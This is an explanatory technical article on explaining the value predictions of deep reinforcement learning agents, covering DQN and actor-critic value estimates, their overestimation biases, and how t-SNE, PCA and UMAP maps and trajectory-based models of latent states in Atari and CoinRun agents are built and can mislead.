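# Explaining the value predictions of deep reinforcement learning agents with visualisation and saliency maps

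## What a value prediction is and what it means to explain one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent receives a state, selects an action, and gets back a reward and the next state. Its policy, written π, assigns a probability to every possible action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, an estimate of the reward still to come, or both. That estimate, the value prediction, is a single number, such as 0.93, computed from an input as large as a game screen. The number alone doesn't show which of the screen's thousands of pixels affected it.

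Most of the evidence on explaining value predictions comes from Atari games and CoinRun. The Atari games, such as Pong and Space Invaders, were made for the Atari 2600 console, and researchers run them in an emulator. The agent receives the pixels on the screen, and its reward is the change in the score. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game built to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. A generator builds each level from a random seed. The character starts at the far left, obstacles kill it on contact, and the only reward comes from a single coin at the far right.

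### Return, V, Q and advantage

The return from step t onward is the sum of the rewards the agent actually receives, with later rewards counting for less:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) used γ = 0.99 for Atari in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. With that value, a reward of 1 that arrives 10 steps later is worth 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 now, and one that arrives 500 steps later is worth less than 0.007. This would be a poor setting for CoinRun, where even an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, and Cobbe and colleagues chose 0.999 instead. With γ = 0.999, a coin 500 steps away is still worth about 0.61.

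V(s) is the average return from state s for an agent that follows its policy from there. Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose going left has a Q of 0.5, going right has a Q of 0.9, and the policy picks each half the time. Then V, which measures how good the situation is, is 0.7. The advantages, which measure how much the choice of action matters in that situation, are −0.2 for left and +0.2 for right.

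All of these are true averages, which nobody can compute exactly for a game like Space Invaders. A network can only estimate them.

### Learning a prediction from the next prediction

An agent could learn values by waiting for each episode to end and comparing its predictions with the returns. Most deep agents take a shortcut through the Bellman equation. For the best possible policy, whose action values carry a star, it reads:

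Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over what may happen next, and the maximum is taken over the next actions a′. The value of an action is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action after it.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues turned this equation into a method for training a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The network takes in the screen and outputs one Q value for each action. During play, the agent usually takes the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one, and it stores each step in a memory. Training draws stored steps at random, uses the network's own predictions for s′ to compute the target y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between y and Q(s, a). If the episode ended at that step, the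 target is just r.

In the earlier example, the correct prediction nine steps before a reward of 1 is 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914. One step earlier there is no reward yet, so the target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.99⁹ = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, which is also correct. The network can learn this value without a training example that contains both the earlier screen and the reward.

An actor-critic has two outputs. The actor gives probabilities over actions and the critic predicts V. In the version that Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, the agent plays for k steps and then forms a target for the critic from the k rewards it collected plus the discounted prediction for the state it reached:

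rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ)

Subtracting V(sₜ) from this target gives an estimate of the advantage. Training makes the action more likely if the estimate is positive and less likely if it is negative, so errors in the critic's value predictions also affect the actor's training.

The meaning of a value prediction depends on the rewards used in training. In their 2013 experiments, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. A prediction of 3 from such a network therefore means roughly three scoring events after discounting, regardless of how many points each adds to the game score. In CoinRun the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, so *Understanding RL Vision*, an interpretability study of one CoinRun agent, treats the value as a time-discounted probability of finishing the level. Even this value is ambiguous.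 With γ = 0.999, a value of 0.95 could mean that the agent is certain to reach the coin in 51 steps, or that the coin is right in front of the agent and it has a 95% chance of reaching it.

### Why the prediction can be wrong

A target that contains a prediction also contains that prediction's error. If the network overestimates the next state's value by 0.3, the target for the current state is 0.297 too high, and the error then spreads to the predictions for earlier states.

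Taking the maximum in a DQN's target also adds an upward bias. Suppose four actions are each truly worth 1 and the network's estimates are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The estimates are right on average, but the target uses the 1.2. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that if all m actions are equally good and the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the average bias is (m − 1)/(m + 1). The games in the first DQN experiments had between 4 and 18 actions, which correspond to biases of 0.6 and about 0.89.

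They then compared DQN's predictions with the discounted returns that the trained agents later collected. The predictions were too high in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores dropped as the predictions climbed, but in Pong the agent played optimally despite a slight overestimate. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to pick the best next action and an older copy of the network to estimate that action's value.

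Double DQN reduced overestimation without removing it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that it still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games, all except Montezuma's Revenge. Their method trains two value functions, each supplying values for the other's targets, and it lowered the overestimation in 42 of the 57 games. When they gave each function a separate network, the predictions were often too low instead. A critic's target contains no maximum, so a critic avoids this source of overestimation, but it still inherits errors from later predictions.

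Predictions can still follow the return closely within an episode. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) plots both for its best agents in Asterix and Asteroids, over episodes of 4,500 steps. The curves match very well for most of each episode, but the predictions overshoot at the end, probably because the episodes hit a time limit and nothing on the screen showed that the reward was about to stop.

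However, a gap between prediction and return in one episode is weak evidence of an error. V is the average return over everything that might happen next, so even a perfect V would differ from the return of most single episodes. The same paper reports predictions that were too high for short games of SZ-Tetris, a variant of Tetris, as one would expect from a correct average over short and long games. A gap that persists over many episodes, like the ones in the Atari comparisons, is much harder to attribute to chance.

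### From the screen to the number

The network that van Hasselt and colleagues used takes the last four frames of the game, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, which gives 28,224 numbers. An encoder turns these into 512 numbers, called the latent state h. The encoder has three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by one fully connected layer. A final layer turns h into one Q value per action. In the actor-critic of Mnih and colleagues, one encoder produces the h from which both the policy and the value are computed.

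The input contains only part of the state. Four frames show which way a ball is moving, which a single frame cannot, but they don't show a distant time limit. The CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision* receives one 64 by 64 pixel image, with two shaded squares in a corner showing the character's speed. Information missing from the input cannot affect the prediction, so it cannot help explain it.

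Where the last layer is linear, the final step is simple arithmetic:

V = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The weights w and the constant b are fixed once training ends. If a toy network has three hidden units with h = (2, 0, 1), w = (0.3, −0.5, 0.1) and b = 0.05, then V = 0.6 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.75. The first unit contributes 0.6, most of the total. A DQN has a separate set of weights for each action, and the value of each action is calculated the same way.

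Two screens with the same latent state must get the same value, however different they look, but screens with different latent states can also get the same value. In the toy network, for example, h = (0, 0, 7) also gives 0.75, so equal values don't prove that the network processes two situations the same way.

The formula divides the value exactly among the hidden units, but it doesn't show what on the screen made the first unit equal 2. That depends on the encoder, which is nonlinear and accounts for most of the difficulty in explaining the value.

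### Three questions about one number

Someone who asks why the network predicts 0.75 may want to know which situations the network treats alike. To find out, researchers collect latent states from many moments of play and see which ones lie close together. They first reduce the states from 512 dimensions to two so that they can plot them, using a method such as t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. The plot can show that a prediction belongs to a group, such as screens with few enemies left, but not which features of the screen placed it in that group.

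An agent's value prediction changes during an episode. In an early example from 2013, Mnih and colleagues plotted the predicted value over 30 frames of Seaquest, a game in which the player fires torpedoes at enemies. The value jumped when an enemy appeared on the left of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back to roughly its starting level after the enemy disappeared. A sensible value function should behave this way. But the enemy and the torpedo were moving at the same time, and other things on the screen may have changed too, so we can't separate their effects from the curve alone.

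Finding out which parts of the screen produced this estimate requires a saliency map or an intervention, such as deleting the enemy and running the network again. It also requires a comparison, because an estimate is high or low only relative to something else. Changing a pixel very slightly, blurring a patch and replacing the whole screen with black are different comparisons, and they may pick out different objects.

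### The critic, the actor and the return

Research on explaining reinforcement learning does not always treat value predictions as a separate thing to explain. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. It has no separate category for value predictions, and it places analyses of DQN latent spaces under explaining the policy. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour (chiefly the expected return) and predictions of those outcomes. It argues that earlier work using Shapley values, which divide credit among inputs, often confuses the three.

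The paper's example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. Each sign shows the direction and distance to the destination, but the car uses only the direction. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, although the route to the left is equally long. The direction on that sign explains the car's behaviour but doesn't affect how far the car travels. The distance on the sign has no influence on the car, but an observer predicting the length of the trip would rely on it.

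The same separation applies inside a game-playing network. A DQN uses its Q values both to predict and to choose, but adding 5 to all of them would change the prediction without changing the choice. An object that raises all the Q values equally can therefore have a large effect on the predicted value without affecting the action. Explaining the action requires looking at the differences between Q values.

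In an actor-critic, the critic, which predicts value, and the actor, which chooses actions, can represent different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) gave the two separate encoders and trained them on Procgen, a set of games with procedurally generated levels. Compared with the latent states of a shared encoder, the critic's held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's held 20% less. The critic's held 48% less information about which action the agent had taken between two steps, and the actor's held 23% more. In agents with separate encoders, a map of the critic's latent states is therefore a poor guide to the actor. With a shared encoder, the actor and critic use the same latent states.

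The difference between the critic and the return is clearest when the critic is wrong. In one CoinRun episode in *Understanding RL Vision*, the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. A correct explanation of the critic has to include that shape, while an explanation of the return would leave it out because the error was too brief to change what the agent did.

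## Maps of the network's latent states

Researchers plot a network's latent states on a two-dimensional map to see which situations the network treats alike, and they often colour the points by predicted value. Saulières lists only three papers under latent-space visualisation, all about deep Q-networks, but papers on other subjects also use such maps as supporting evidence.

### How t-SNE places the points

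Most of these maps come from t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). It starts by turning the distances between latent states into probabilities. The probability that state i would pick state j as its neighbour is:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two latent states, and the sum runs over every state except i. The width σᵢ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. If three other states lie at distances 1, 2 and 4 from state i, their probabilities are about 0.817, 0.182 and 0.0005 when σᵢ = 1, and about 0.54, 0.37 and 0.08 when σᵢ = 2.

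The user sets these widths indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each state should have, typically between 5 and 50. Perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the probabilities. In the example, the perplexity is about 1.6 with the narrow width and 2.5 with the wide one. The algorithm searches for the width that gives each state the chosen perplexity. States in crowded regions get smaller widths than isolated states, so a tight group and a loose group can look equally dense on the map.

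The algorithm then averages the two directions to give each pair a single similarity, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of states. It also needs a similarity for each pair of points on the map. If yᵢ is the map position of state i, that similarity is:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The sum runs over all pairs. This is a Student t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve in the first formula, meaning that it falls off much more slowly with distance. The change is necessary because a flat map has too little room. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but on a page only three can. Heavy tails let moderately dissimilar states be placed far apart on the map. A pair with a weight of 0.01 before normalisation would be 2.1 apart under a bell curve, exp(−d²), and almost 10 apart under the t-distribution.

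Finally, the algorithm moves the points to make the map similarities match the original ones. It minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The points start at random positions near the centre. Each pair then acts like a spring that pulls the points together if they are too far apart for their similarity and pushes them apart if they are too close. t-SNE penalises separating two true neighbours heavily, because p is large and q is small, but penalises placing two unrelated states side by side only lightly. It is therefore much better at keeping neighbours together than at preserving larger distances.

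t-SNE can place similar items close together very well. Van der Maaten and Hinton used it to map 6,000 images of handwritten digits, drawing on neighbour information from all 60,000 images, and then classified each digit by the label of its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.75% using the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% using only the two map coordinates.

### How PCA and UMAP differ

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the latent states vary most and plots each state by its position along the first two. Each axis is a fixed weighted sum of hidden units, which makes a PCA plot easier to interpret and to reproduce than a t-SNE map. PCA keeps very different states apart, but because it is linear, it usually can't also keep very similar states close together when the data lie on a curved surface.

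UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) starts, like t-SNE, from each state's nearest neighbours. It joins them in a weighted graph and arranges the graph on the page, pulling linked states together and pushing unlinked ones apart. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), a study of the internal states of language models, describes t-SNE as sensitive to fine-grained clusters and UMAP as balancing local and global structure to produce stable maps. However, *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) points out that UMAP also involves chance, so two runs with the same settings may give different results.

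None of these methods uses the predicted values to place the points. Researchers add the colours afterwards.

### The Space Invaders map

In 2015 the team that developed DQN published a t-SNE map of two hours of the agent playing Space Invaders. Each point represented the last hidden layer's response to one game state. The point's colour showed V, which for a DQN is the highest of its Q values in that state.

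The predicted value was high for screens full of enemies, which offer plenty to shoot, and also for nearly clear screens, because clearing the last few enemies brings a new wave. Half-cleared screens had lower values, since they have fewer targets than a full screen and the next wave is still far enough away to be heavily discounted. For example, if a new wave is worth 5 when it arrives and γ is 0.99, it adds about 4.1 to the value 20 steps beforehand but only 0.7 when it is 200 steps away.

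Some screens from late in a level were mapped close together and had similar values even though the player's bunkers were in visibly different condition. The team explained this by saying that the bunkers matter little by then. A comparison of pixels would miss this kind of grouping. The explanation is plausible, but it came from looking at screenshots. Testing it would mean adding or removing bunkers and running the network again.

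The team also made a map that combined two hours of the agent's play with 30 minutes of a human's. The two sets of points formed similar structures with overlapping clusters, so the network's way of organising situations also applied to play other than its own.

### Colouring the map by features of the game

Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor turned this kind of map into a general procedure in *Graying the black box* (2016). They trained DQNs on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman and recorded 120,000 game states, each with 512 activations from the last hidden layer. They reduced the 512 activations to 50 dimensions with PCA, then drew the map with a fast approximation of t-SNE.

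Next they made separate colourings of the same map, one for the predicted value and others for features they had extracted from the game's frames with code written for each game. These features included the oxygen level in Seaquest, the number of bricks left in Pacman, and whether the ball in Breakout had a clear path through the wall. If the value and oxygen colourings look alike, the predicted value is probably related to oxygen. Their tool also displayed the game screen and a saliency map for any point, and let the user step forwards and backwards through an episode.

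In Breakout, a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around above the bricks. The predicted value rose gradually as the agent dug and peaked when the tunnel was finished, just before a run of quick rewards. One cluster of states came from an emulator bug that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. These states had high values like the other tunnel states, although the screen showed bricks still in the way. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the network's representation reflects how the game behaves as well as how the screen looks.

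The results were less favourable for Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, collects divers and has to surface for air. The predicted values closely followed the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies on the screen. Divers did not raise the values, whether they were waiting to be collected or already on board. Yet states with a diver on board formed their own clusters, so the network represented the diver but gave it little or no weight in the value.

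The game's rewards help explain this. Shooting an enemy earns points immediately, while divers earn points only after the player has collected six and surfaced. Clipping rewards to 1 during training also shrank the bonus. This agent never collected more than two divers, so predicting no diver bonus was correct for the way it played. A diver on board is still useful because the player loses a life by surfacing without one. A perfect value function for this agent would probably assign some value to a diver when oxygen is low.

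The effect of clipping was also visible in Pacman. A bonus box worth 100 points occasionally appears in the maze, but clipping reduces its reward to 1, the same as an ordinary brick. States with a visible box formed a cluster with low values. Clipping explains why the box added so little, but it doesn't fully explain the low values, since an extra reward of 1 should still raise them slightly. Those states may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as the number of bricks left.

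The maps also revealed an apparent flaw in the input. A DQN needs several frames, but the earlier frames don't exist at the start of an episode, so the standard method replaces them with zeros. These starting states formed isolated groups on the map, and Zahavy and colleagues report that the network predicted the wrong values for them. They suggested repeating the first frame instead, but left testing this to others. The most practical use of a map may be to find odd groups of inputs that nobody thought to check.

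The method can only reveal features that somebody thought to extract, and the relationships it finds are correlations. For example, oxygen runs down as time passes, and other things change over the same period, so a match between oxygen and value does not prove that the network uses the oxygen bar.

### Why distance on a map is not difference in value

It is tempting to assume that two points far apart on a map have very different values. This would be wrong even if the map preserved every distance perfectly. With a linear last layer, the difference in value between two latent states is:

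V(h) − V(h′) = w·(h − h′)

The difference in value between two latent states depends on how far apart they are in the direction of the weights w. In a toy network with two hidden units, w = (10, 0.1) and b = 0, the latent state (1, 0) has a value of 10. The state (1, 5) is 5 away from it and has a value of 10.5, while (1.3, 0) is only 0.3 away and has a value of 13.

In a DQN with 512 hidden units and 18 actions, the latent state can move in at least 494 independent directions without changing any Q value. A map can show large separations along those directions even though they have no effect on the prediction. The divers in Seaquest may be a milder case, in which the latent state moves in a direction that the last layer weights very little. This could be checked by comparing the shift that a diver causes with the last layer's weights.

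The difference in value between two latent states is at most the length of w multiplied by the distance between them. In the toy network the length of w is about 10, so two states that are 0.01 apart can differ in value by at most about 0.1. Latent states that are close enough must therefore have similar values, so smooth patches of colour on a map are partly guaranteed by arithmetic and are weak evidence that the network has organised the game sensibly. It is more informative to find two separate clusters with the same colour, as in Space Invaders, and ask what distinguishes them.

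PCA has a related problem, because it keeps the directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones that most affect the critic's output or the Q values. Suppose that in the toy network the second unit varies between 0 and 5 during play while the first varies only between 1 and 1.3. The main axis of a PCA plot would then follow the second unit almost exactly, although the first unit causes most of the variation in value. The same problem could arise when researchers use PCA to reduce the number of dimensions before running t-SNE.

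### Maps that change from run to run

t-SNE starts from random positions and can settle into different arrangements. Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal demonstrated this on a CoinRun agent in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (2024). They collected nearly 25,000 states and drew the map, then drew it again with half of the states and once more with a different random seed. The layout changed drastically each time, although the agent was exactly the same.

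Clusters can also be artefacts. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) cites a project to sequence the genomes of a million Americans, which drew criticism for a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. The plot contained well-defined clusters that UMAP had produced, and it did not show the uncertainty. The paper recommends running the method many times and displaying how much the points move, but warns that a layout can be stable across runs while fitting noise.

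A t-SNE map can also miss clusters that exist in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) reviews earlier work on real datasets whose clear clusters t-SNE failed to show, even after reasonable tuning. A map without clusters is therefore not good evidence that the network does not separate states into groups.

A safer approach is to use the map for ideas and test them on the original vectors. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* does this by computing all of its measurements before any projection. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) does something similar for agents in mazes. It compares the distance between two learned representations with the length of the shortest path between the two positions, using a rank correlation, where 1 means that the two orderings match perfectly. The representations depend on a planning horizon:

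| Horizon | Pairs up to 8 steps apart | Pairs farther apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| 4096 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

At a horizon of 1, the representation orders nearby positions almost perfectly, but its larger distances are unrelated to the maze. So even in the original space, distances can be meaningful at only some scales. The paper's t-SNE plots are harder to judge by eye because each was rotated and reflected to fit the maze as well as possible.

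Clustering scores can also be misleading. The silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* notes that this score can be low even when a neighbour-based map would show the groups clearly.

### Training the map together with the agent

Zhang and colleagues built a module to avoid the instability of t-SNE. A small extra network converts each latent state into two coordinates. Like t-SNE, it learns to match the similarities between pairs of states before and after the reduction, but it calculates both sets of similarities with the same t-distribution. Eight reference points in the resulting plane define the clusters, and each state belongs to the cluster of its nearest point. The module then adds the cluster's number to the latent state from which the agent chooses its action. The module trains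 alongside the agent, which learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor-critic method.

Changing the random seed or removing half of the states did not change the new map. The method almost guarantees this, because the extra network is a fixed function once training ends and always puts a given latent state in the same place. The test doesn't show whether training the agent again would produce a similar map.

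People found the clusters easy to interpret. Zhang and colleagues cut episodes into clips by cluster and hired 15 people to watch clips from two of three games each (Jumper, FruitBot and Ninja). They rated whether the clips in a cluster showed one consistent skill, whether the clips matched a written description, and whether the skills helped them understand the agent. Average ratings ranged from 4.10 to 4.50 out of 5. It is hard to know how impressive these ratings are, because the raters saw no alternative clustering for comparison, such as clips cut at random.

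In all three games, screens differed more from their cluster's average image after training than before, which is better evidence that the clusters reflect more than similar pixels. The average pixel distance rose from 87.6 to 141.5 in Ninja, but only from 104.6 to 110.3 in Jumper.

In Jumper, the agent searches for carrots with the help of a radar. The radar, rather than the carrot, apparently determined one cluster that seemed to represent the agent touching a carrot below it. Some screens in the cluster contained no carrot, and when Zhang and colleagues erased the carrot from a screen that had one, the screen stayed in the cluster. They edited only one screen, but the result shows how easily a sensible label for a cluster can be wrong and how little work it takes to check the label with an intervention.

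The main drawback is that the module changes the network it is supposed to explain. In CoinRun, t-SNE showed no clear clusters for an ordinary PPO agent, but many small, distinct ones for agents with the module. The module probably produced at least some of this grouping, although the modified agents scored about as well as ordinary ones. The method also can't map an agent already trained without the module. And the maps don't explain why the critic predicts a high number in one cluster and a low one in another, because the clusters describe skills and positions, and the maps are not coloured by value.

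### A readable map does not mean a good agent

When a map of an agent's representation resembles its environment, the agent seems to have learned something useful. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to a t-SNE map of an encoder's representations of 10,000 evenly spaced positions in Pointmass, a simple environment. With one training method, different positions collapse onto similar representations. Adding a term that pushes representations apart makes the map resemble the layout of the environment.

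Touati, Rapin and Ollivier found that this kind of resemblance is a poor guide to performance. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2023), they tested agents that learn from a fixed set of exploration data, without rewards, and must then pursue a new goal immediately. They compared 11 methods, most of which differ in how they learn to represent a state, and drew t-SNE maps for a maze.

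An autoencoder, which learns to compress a state and reconstruct it, produced a recognisable picture of the maze, as did a model trained to predict the next state. Features based on the graph Laplacian, which capture how positions connect to one another, produced a map that nobody could interpret. On one set of exploration data, the average scores for reaching goals in the maze were 4 for the autoencoder, 8 for the prediction model and 707 for the Laplacian features. Three other methods had both readable maps and scores above 700, so the readability of a method's map didn't indicate how well it would score.

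This is because these agents can only represent a reward that is a weighted sum of their features. An autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly by storing the position (x, y), which makes a clear map. But no weighted sum of x and y is high at one spot in the middle of the maze and low everywhere around it, so the agent can't represent a goal there. Touati and colleagues also counted how many independent directions each set of features used. The autoencoder used about 31% of the available directions, the prediction model about 15%, and the Laplacian features all of them. This count, made on the original vectors, matched performance in the maze, while the pictures did not.

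The experiment concerns general-purpose state features in a small maze, and it measures success at reaching goals, not the accuracy of a value prediction. But the same reasoning applies to a critic with a linear last layer, which needs hidden units whose weighted sum can produce the right value. A two-dimensional picture can't show whether they meet that requirement.

### Whose latent space is on the map?

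A map can also show the wrong network. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compares five agents trained on CoinRun. For each agent, Pandev trained a separate variational autoencoder on screens from the agent's play. The autoencoder compresses each image to 32 numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. UMAP plots of the compressed images showed compact, well-separated clusters for an agent with a transformer and a curiosity reward, and a diffuse cloud for a DQN. Pandev interprets the difference as evidence about how well each agent organises its internal representations, but the plots show the autoencoders' representations of the screens.

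However, the autoencoder receives only the screens that the agent visited, not the agent's activations or weights. If two agents with completely different networks visited the same screens, this method would give them the same map, apart from random variation in training the autoencoder. The plots may show something about exploration, since an agent that keeps dying near the start will produce a narrow range of images. But they are not maps of the agents' latent states, and they can't explain the agents' value predictions. That would require plotting activations from the layer that the value is computed from.

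## Following episodes through latent space

A map of latent states shows which situations a network groups together, but not the order in which the agent reaches them. Joining the points in order of play shows which way the agent moves between groups, whether it repeats the same loop, and where it enters and leaves each group. This path helps explain value predictions, since a group may have a high value either because the agent collects rewards there or because it collects them in the next group along the path.

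A path drawn on a projection is subject to the projection's distortions. Agrawal and McComb measured these distortions in *Comparing Strategies for Visualizing the High-Dimensional Exploration Behavior of CPS Design Agents*, for agents that improve the design of a racecar or a quadcopter step by step. They sampled a million pairs of designs and correlated the pairs' original distances with their distances on the map. TriMap and PaCMAP in the table are newer methods that try to preserve both neighbours and the larger layout.

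| Method | Racecar | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| PaCMAP | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| TriMap | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| t-SNE | 0.04 | −0.13 |
| UMAP | −0.11 | −0.17 |

These paths run through designs rather than latent states, but the same warning applies. The length and direction of a long arrow on a t-SNE map may mean almost nothing. The order of the visits is more reliable because it comes from the recorded game, not the projection.

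### The Breakout tunnel and the Seaquest refuelling route

Zahavy and colleagues drew arrows between consecutive states on three-dimensional t-SNE maps of their DQNs. In Breakout, three clusters contain the states in which the agent is digging the tunnel on the left, and the predicted value climbs to its peak during this stage. The ball is heading for the tunnel in one cluster, on the right of the screen in another, and bouncing back off a brick in the third. Once the agent enters these clusters, it stays in them until the tunnel is complete. Every transition from the digging clusters to the later ones passes through a single point on the map.

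Zahavy and colleagues interpret this stage as an option, a behaviour that lasts many steps and has its own starting states, policy and stopping rule. This one ends when the tunnel is finished. Without the arrows, the map would show three clusters with rising values, but not that they form a single stage with one exit.

The narrow exit results partly from the rules of Breakout, because the ball can't normally get above the wall until there is an opening. Some of the rise in value would also occur with any accurate prediction. While a reward approaches and no other reward arrives, the correct value grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step, so it doubles in about 69 steps when γ = 0.99. The path therefore can't show whether the gap in the bricks itself raises the prediction.

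Following the order of play also revealed a weakness in the agent that no single screenshot would show. When only a few bricks were left, the agent returned to the same states many times because the ball was bouncing in a fixed pattern without hitting any bricks.

In Seaquest, the path to the surface begins when the agent picks up a diver. The agent enters at the start of the path if it has plenty of oxygen and further along if it doesn't. It keeps shooting enemies until its oxygen becomes critical, then rises to the surface. All transitions from the low-oxygen cluster lead to the same small area of the map, and from there the path jumps to a cluster where the oxygen bar is refilling. The map has a second refilling area for when the agent surfaces before using up its oxygen.

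The path shows a competent refuelling routine, but the predicted value does not rise as the agent gets close to refuelling. This looks like an error in the value function. If the agent reliably refuels, a correct prediction should already include the points it will score afterwards, although the trip delays them.

### Turning the paths into a small model

Reading arrows by eye is slow and subjective, so the same research group automated it. Reinforcement learning usually describes a game as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. An Atari game has too many states for anyone to read such a description. The group's semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP) shortens it by replacing individual states with clusters and single actions with skills that last for several steps.

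*Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) presented the first version, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016) added more criteria for choosing a model. Zahavy and colleagues use a toy example to show why the choice of features matters. An agent in a maze must fetch a ball and bring it back. If the features are only its coordinates, the outward and return journeys overlap and fall into the same clusters. Mirroring the coordinates of the return journey, so that x becomes 2L − x in a maze of width L, separates the two journeys, and each cluster then corresponds to one stage of the task. The hope is that a DQN's latent states already separate the stages of a task in this way.

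For the Atari games, each state has three features: its two t-SNE coordinates and the network's predicted value, all rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A modified version of k-means then groups the states. Standard k-means alternates between assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. It ignores time, so a path that wobbles near a boundary would keep switching clusters. The modified version compares each centre with a window of the path, which includes the state and the w states on either side.

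Suppose there is only one feature, the centres are at 0 and 10, and three consecutive states are at 2, 6 and 3. Standard K-means assigns the middle state to the centre at 10. With w = 1, the squared distance summed over the three states is 4 + 36 + 9 = 49 to the centre at 0 and 64 + 16 + 49 = 129 to the centre at 10, so the middle state is assigned to the centre at 0, like its neighbours.

A skill is a move from one cluster to another. Its length is the average number of steps between entering the first cluster and leaving for the second, and its reward is the average discounted reward collected over those steps. The transition probabilities come from counting which cluster the agent goes to next. The method ignores visits shorter than two steps and drops transitions with a probability below 0.1.

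The model needs probabilities for two reasons, even though the games are deterministic and a DQN chooses the action with the highest Q value. First, Baram and colleagues let the agent choose at random 5% of the time, so the chance of getting through a 20-step skill without a random choice is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Second, a cluster may contain several kinds of situation with different exits.

### Choosing between models

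The result depends on the number of clusters, the window and the random start of K-means. Zahavy and colleagues tried 15 to 25 clusters and windows of 1 to 7, which makes 77 combinations, and compared them on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Value error | The gap between the model's values and the network's average predictions |
| Inertia | The spread of states around their cluster centres |
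| Intensity factor | Steps that leave a cluster, relative to steps that stay inside it |
| Entropy | How unpredictable the next cluster is |

Lower is better for all four. Baram and colleagues define the intensity factor the other way up, as the share of steps that stay, and prefer high values, so both versions favour clusters in which the agent spends longer. The formula for entropy is:

e = −Σᵢ |Cᵢ| Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

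|Cᵢ| is the number of states in cluster i and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of going from cluster i to cluster j. A cluster with only one exit adds nothing to the total. A cluster with two equally likely exits adds log 2, about 0.69, for each of its states.

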